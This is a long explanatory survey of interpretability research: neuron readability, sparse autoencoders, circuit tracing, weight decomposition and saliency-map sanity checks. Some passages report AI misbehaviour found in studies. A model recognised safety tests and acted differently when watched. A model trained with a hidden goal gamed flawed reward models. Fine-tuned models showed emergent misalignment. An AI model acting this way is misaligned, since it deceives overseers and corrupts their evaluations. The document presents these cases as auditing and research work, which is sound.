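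He also tried a more extreme test on an early layer of InceptionV1, which 高 describes. He cut the layer's 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable, and one responded to the curves and loops that ten neurons had previously divided up by angle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect little superposition in that layer even if it were common elsewhere. Nearly every photograph contains curves, and in the toy model superposition lowers the error only when features are rare. The comparison across sizes is a fairer test because it includes the last layer, where features such as a particular kind of car are rare.

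### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, extends to something related, and then extends to something related to that. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

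We can tell this apart from superposition by watching the neuron during training. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should go through a series of sensible intermediate steps, whereas superposition can combine two unrelated things without any. He says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even in the original InceptionV1 architecture, the least readable neurons he could find had come to respond to related things rather than arbitrary ones.

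Even so, a series of sensible steps can leave a neuron responding to things very different from those it first responded to. In 高's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond also to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. Knowing the history makes such a neuron less mysterious, but a person who sees it fire still has to find out which of these things it is responding to.

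### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, but many current language models compute

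activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where "gate" and "up" are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The SiLU function behaves much like a smooth ReLU. It turns 3 into about 2.86 and −3 into about −0.14. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if "up" is 2 and −5.7 if "up" is −2. With a gate of −3, it stays within about 0.3 of zero for the same values of "up". The gate therefore controls whether the neuron does much at all, and "up" controls the direction, so one neuron can have strong activations of both signs for different reasons.

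Counting poles makes the result look tidier than counting neurons would. The V-shape neuron, for example, has two clean poles, one for V shapes and one for round shapes, but someone counting neurons might say that it has two functions.

The results of the census also depend on how weak an activation it includes. A neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A Titanic neuron fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. If the census includes these weak responses, more neurons will be classed as responding to several related things. Researchers must also decide whether to set the cut-off by percentile or as a fraction of the strongest activation, and whether to count the same idiom in two languages as one thing or two.

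Imperfect tools can also lower the count of readable neurons. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because Cammarata's tool looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the smaller samples he studied more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He advises against taking any single score too seriously.

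Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But those studies used different models, tools and criteria, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

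### Testing the descriptions

A person can find a plausible theme in almost any list of examples, so a description needs a test it could fail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, instead of one large block. A router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

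They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This small average rise could still hide serious damage on some tokens. If all tokens started with the same loss, for example, leaving 99 in 100 unaffected and nearly quadrupling the loss on the other one would produce the same average rise.

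They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". A neuron has one mode if it plays the same role in the same kind of circuit each time. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic, but even these had few modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

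AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
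- A model used the description to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. The description "mentions of Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly any other text, so passages about Utah would better test its precision. The simulation test is more demanding because the model has to predict the neuron's activation strength at each token, and the score depends on how well that model performs. The writing test is also good evidence, since a description that merely summarised the original examples would probably not lead to new ones that activate the neuron more strongly.

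All of this applies best to strong activations. Neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions are also most accurate in those ranges. Weak activations are much more common, and the argument about them is mainly that the model can do without them.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Before Goodfire returned to neurons, the research lab Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that they involve few neurons and still account for what the model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace which neurons contribute to a particular output. They find that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features that many researchers had extracted from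 activations by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. If that holds generally, researchers can trace circuits without training a second network first.

Most work so far describes neurons by the inputs that make them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks instead at what a neuron contributes. The layers of a transformer all add to a running total called the residual stream. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, so only the size and sign of its contribution can change. That makes a neuron's output simpler to study than its inputs, which can vary endlessly.

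They use the J-lens to turn an output vector into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how fast each later quantity in a computation changes when an earlier one changes slightly. Suppose moving 0.01 along some direction would raise the final score of "John" by 0.02 and that of "Mary" by 0.001. The lens would then rank "John" above "Mary" for that direction. Since a Jacobian describes small changes, the lens may be less accurate for a neuron that fires very strongly.

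One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, fires both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An earlier automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention the name. As with the V shapes, a pairing that looked arbitrary had a common element that the earlier method missed.

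In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread out, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

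The 1 percent figure depends on treating whatever the lens shows as the concept. A readout in words can't easily distinguish two people called John, and a later layer might depend on the difference. The figure and Cammarata's 90 percent support each other, but the first measures what a neuron adds on one occasion, while the second concerns everything that makes a pole fire.

Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. They picked neurons by reading what activates them and what they add, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

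They also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models with emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. This agrees with the earlier finding that misaligned behaviour draws on directions already in the model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Testing only the model's answers could easily miss this, so readable neurons can be valuable even to someone who doesn't understand the whole model.

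### A smaller share of a larger number

The 92.2 percent that Tigges and colleagues could remove comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

In every family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs went up about twentyfold:

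| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For anyone who hopes to follow a model's reasoning, the number of neurons matters more than the share. At one neuron description per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the 286,000 descriptions for a single token.

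This is a high estimate of what an explanation needs, because the neurons have to preserve nearly everything the model does with the token. Researchers usually have a narrower question, such as why the model answered "John", and the circuits of Arora and colleagues leave out neurons that don't affect the answer. But narrow circuits only help with questions that researchers think to ask.

The group also questions the 7.8 percent figure, because Goodfire's test left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai includes this expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

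Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens that each expert receives. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not done this for the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also didn't check whether neuron descriptions are accurate, but they plan to test the 90 percent claim separately.

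### Which texts, and which neurons together

A description may also fit only the kind of text it was based on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that we study a model's internals mainly to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of texts is crucial. The post recommends tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), system prompts, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should let us predict more about what the model will do than we could from reading the prompt.

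The post reports no experiments, but some evidence supports the worry. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The cat-and-car neuron is arguably another case, since researchers misread it for years because their dataset was full of cats and dogs. Tigges and colleagues generated text that goes beyond their collection, but it was designed to fit the descriptions. Prompts designed to make the descriptions fail would be a harder test.

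*MIT Technology Review* collected reactions from other researchers who doubted that the essay changes much, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, when Cammarata himself called it a working hypothesis, but less so after the November experiments. Potts's point about the underlying problems still holds if the hard problem is how neurons work together.

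Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent conflict less than they seem to, because someone could correctly label 90 percent of the poles and still be able to explain hardly any of what the model does with them. There is no agreed measure of understanding, though, so Hilton's number is best read as "almost nothing".

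Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the analysis of the modular addition network, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving specific safety problems, as he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Shone and Dunlap's second paper is close to that approach, and readable neurons could help with it even if complete explanations remain out of reach.

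Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From neurons to whole computations

The XOR network from the start shows why combinations matter. Neuron a measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and neuron b measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁, so the output a + b is the distance between the inputs. If we change one outgoing weight so that the output is a − b, the neurons and their descriptions stay the same, but the network now computes x₁ − x₂. For the input (0, 1), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. So we can't work out what a network computes from descriptions of its neurons alone, even if they are complete and correct. We also need to know how the neurons are connected.

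In a transformer, descriptions of neurons leave out attention as well as the connections between neurons. Attention was part of what distinguished the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

If the 2026 findings hold up, researchers would not need to worry that a second network had introduced the features they were studying. They could trace a circuit through the model's own neurons, check each step by switching neurons off, and compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning. They would also have reason to think that the groupings inside a neuron usually make sense, so an odd grouping would be worth studying.

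But the weak activations that researchers set aside could still matter for rare behaviour, which is often what a safety team is looking for. Søgaard's argument that size alone can make a model opaque also applies even if each neuron is clear.

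## What do sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing recover?

Before the neuron results of 2026, interpretability researchers mostly studied features instead of neurons. They trained a second network to extract the features from a model's activations, then traced how those features affect one another. This work has explained in detail how commercial language models produce some of their answers. But the second network always loses part of the original computation, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour.

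### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x from one place in a model, rewrites them as a longer list f in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. Each row of Wₑ measures how strongly one feature is present, the bias bₑ sets a threshold, and the ReLU turns everything below it into zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions in the amounts given by f, plus a constant b_d. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the loss that training minimises:

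‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. The model under study doesn't change during this training.

The pentagon from the earlier toy model shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose two activations store five features as directions of length 1, and only feature 1 is present, so x is its direction. An encoder that multiplies each dot product by 1.447 and subtracts 0.447 gets 1, 0, −1.618, −1.618 and 0. After the ReLU only feature 1 is left, and the decoder returns x exactly. But 1.618 of feature 2 plus 1.618 of feature 5 also adds up to x, so the first term is the same for both descriptions. The second term is lower for the correct description, at λ compared with about 3.24λ for the other.

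The penalty also makes feature values too small. If the correct value of a feature is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10 percent too short. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features. In versions with the penalty, researchers usually hold the decoder's columns at length 1, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every column.

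An autoencoder may have millions of features, so a language model usually writes their labels. Researchers score a label much as they score a neuron's description, by how well a judge model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported better scores for features than for the alternatives it tested, but all scores were lower when the test used only random passages than when it included the strongest-activating ones. Labels can also be wrong in simple domains. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at first took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

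Researchers test what a feature does by changing its value, decoding the result and running the rest of the model on the altered activations. In image generators, for example, they have multiplied the features for an unwanted concept by a negative number to stop the model from drawing it. This works only if the autoencoder has a feature for that concept, which is not guaranteed, as Cirillo and colleagues point out.

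### What the reconstruction loses

Replacing x with x̂ inside the model makes the model worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which an autoencoder with 16 million features stood in for a single layer. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

That sounds worse than it would look in the model's output, because loss falls very slowly late in training. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a loss less than 5 percent above the original corresponds to only 27 percent of the training computation. Still, whatever GPT-4 gained from most of its training is what people would most like to explain.

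### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A good label score might also come from the text itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and then judged whether highlighted words fitted the labels. Trained and random versions of the larger models got similar scores. In a control, the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

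A possible explanation for the control result is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, and any particular word is rare, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, which supports this explanation. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

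The result shows that an accurate label is poor evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it. Interventions are better evidence, since changing a learned feature should change the model's answer in a way that fits the label. Autoencoders may still find something real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Tracing one answer

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but explaining an answer also requires showing how features in one layer lead to features in the next. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace these links in four steps.

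Circuit tracing starts with training a replacement for the model's neurons. The replacement is built from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. For each prompt, the method then adds the difference between the real and predicted outputs back in as error terms and copies the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, however inaccurate the transcoder's predictions are.

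The second step is to build a graph of influences, called an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. One feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. If a feature for saying a capital contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.3, the total input is 3.2. The contributions can be added because the attention patterns are fixed.

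Such a graph can have millions of links, so the third step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the table of these direct influences, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence along paths of every length. A path with links of 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, contributes 0.2. Nodes with little influence on the output are removed from the graph by an algorithm. In one example, a light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, and the standard setting left 55 nodes with a score of 0.70.

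The pruned graph is a hypothesis, which the fourth step tests by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to lead to Austin. It also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

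When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

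Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why the other prompts fail

Some of circuit tracing's failures come from attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model attended to that earlier mention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding them to the graph.

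Other failures come from the transcoder. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature active in all of them. They group overly specific features by hand, which takes time and judgement.

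The replacement may also reach the right output in a different way from the model. Without the corrections for each prompt, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model produced the same next token as that model half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the corrected replacement and the original model. One layer later the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged more with each further layer. The graphs still contain information about the model, since the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

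Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the two groups used different models and different ways of calculating influence, so the comparison remains unresolved.

### Many circuits for one network

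Experiments by Méloux and colleagues on small logical networks suggest that a circuit can pass every test without being the only correct explanation. One of their networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried deleting every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on every input. On average, they found about 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

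These readings can describe different algorithms. For example, "one input or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found that both matched its internal causes and effects perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

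Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues don't know whether language models have the same problem, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why.

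One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for many purposes, but two circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. A second is to choose the simplest circuit, but in these experiments that rule never narrowed the candidates to one, and it would be odd to reject an explanation because it has one extra neuron. A third is to set stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

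### When the score depends on the test

Stricter tests need a dependable score, and the usual one is unreliable. To check a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit is supposed to make the model complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original paper reported that the circuit preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

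Miller and colleagues varied the test in ways that seemed equally reasonable. They cut connections instead of whole components, or replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave typical scores well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The score also changed with the order of the names in the sentence.

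The score even depended on whether results were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives the circuit 5/5, or 100 percent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 200)/2, or 137.5 percent. The real circuit's scores varied enormously between prompts, so a good average could hide many cases where it failed.

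Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit should explain. Setting all activations outside the circuit to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing those activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information. In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, three automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the method and the reference circuit used the same kind of replacement. Readers therefore need to know the exact test to interpret a faithfulness score.

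### Splitting the weights instead

The strongest new result of 2026 from this line of work starts from a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose core team works at Goodfire, divide the weights into simple pieces and look for the few that the model needs for each input. They see two advantages over transcoders: the pieces add up to the model's actual weights, and the same method works for attention.

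Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The first layer of our first XOR network has four weights but only one such piece. It reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to neuron a and subtracts it from neuron b. Deleting this piece would not change the answer for the input (1, 1), where it reads zero, but would for (1, 0).

Nobody knows in advance which pieces of a large model an input needs, so a second network learns to rate each piece from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training pushes the ratings down while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when the removable pieces are weakened in any combination. The requirement covers every combination because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both must count as necessary. Testing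 every combination is impossible, so the method tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces switched on, and what share of the original training computation would produce a model that predicts text equally well.

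| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Removable pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a rating above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last row is the one that matters for explanation, since a person would want to read only the necessary pieces. Its figure is close to the 10 percent for GPT-4, but here the pieces replaced almost the whole model instead of one layer. The comparison is only rough because the models differ so much in size.

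The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and they revealed computations spread over several attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts words for emotions as they intended. This is a demanding test because it requires knowing what the weights do, not just which texts activate the pieces.

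The method has weaknesses too. Removing a damaging combination of removable pieces found by a 20-step search left the model writing partly sensible text, but removing one found by a 160-step search destroyed its output. Some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the quantity they read was positive or negative. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained toward the same goal. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 67 million weights.

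### Should researchers keep trying to reverse-engineer models?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then made them a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's December 2025 post, explains why. The team had steadily reduced the reconstruction error but couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. Results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing. The team had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. Attempts to remove knowledge from models also went poorly.

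In the post's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better despite years of work on them.

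The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It still recommends autoencoders for finding what nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues' study of a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal is an example. The model had learned to seek high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in training, for instance by ending a poem with an unrequested verse about the poem itself. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation the researchers tried, and suppressing them cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

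Critics think the new approach will miss the most important discoveries. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only work expected to produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and thought its disappointing results were foreseeable.

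*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability research requires the extra work of examining a model's internals, but under the new approach it competes with methods that skip this work. The projects that survive are then those that beat a benchmark, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. I find this convincing for tasks such as classification, where a simple method can win without explaining anything. It is less convincing for some of the tasks DeepMind proposes, such as finding a model's hidden goal without being told what it is, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

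The weight decomposition is probably the best recent argument for continuing this work, since it made progress on attention, which the first transcoder graphs didn't explain. DeepMind's team says an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, but doesn't say that such work should stop. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described a more modest goal than full reverse-engineering: identifying 90 percent of the concepts a model is using, 90 percent of the time, and relying on other safety methods for the rest.

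## What do attribution maps, probes and verbal readouts show?

Researchers can also study a network without dividing it into features or circuits. They can score each input by its influence on the output (attribution), train a small classifier to read some property from the activations (a probe), or train a language model to describe the activations in words. These methods return an answer for almost any network, and some return a convincing one even for a network that has learned nothing.

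### Scoring the inputs

The simplest attribution method keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the output would change if each input increased slightly. This is the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For the cow-and-camel model that ended with the weights (0.1, 0.3), the gradient is 0.1 for the animal's shape and 0.3 for the background. For an image classifier, researchers display the gradient for every pixel as a saliency map, where brighter pixels have more influence.

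A gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each input feature a share of the whole difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. Researchers switch the features from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders.

Suppose a loan model gives the score 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a high income, x₂ is 1 for high savings, and both are otherwise 0. The baseline is an applicant with neither, who scores 0. An applicant with both scores 5:

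| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2 | 3 |
| Savings first | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The order matters because the last term adds its 2 points only when both inputs are high. Averaging over the two orders splits those points equally. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, usually takes its baseline from the training data. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together from the baseline to their real values and adds up the gradients along the way. It also gives 3 and 2 for this applicant.

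### Maps that don't depend on the weights

A saliency map can look plausible without reflecting what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. If a map explains what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change it a great deal.

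Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which finds important regions using the gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It removes negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, and its maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without training.

Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signed scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. The method multiplies each summed gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so the shape of the bird appears in the map whatever the weights are, and someone who compared the maps by eye could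 easily miss the change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, as in the memorisation experiments described earlier. The Integrated Gradients maps still showed handwritten digits clearly, although these networks had learned nothing general about them.

Passing these tests is necessary but doesn't make a map correct. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. It suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map might therefore change because of noise, even if the original map was misleading. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

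### When an attribution can't answer the question

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably support such predictions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

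Two models with a single input x show the problem:

model A = x, model B = max(0, 4x) − max(0, 6x − 3)

A and B both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so the attribution doesn't show which way to change x to increase the output. The gradients at x = 1 do show this, since they are 1 for A and −2 for B.

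In general, suppose someone uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

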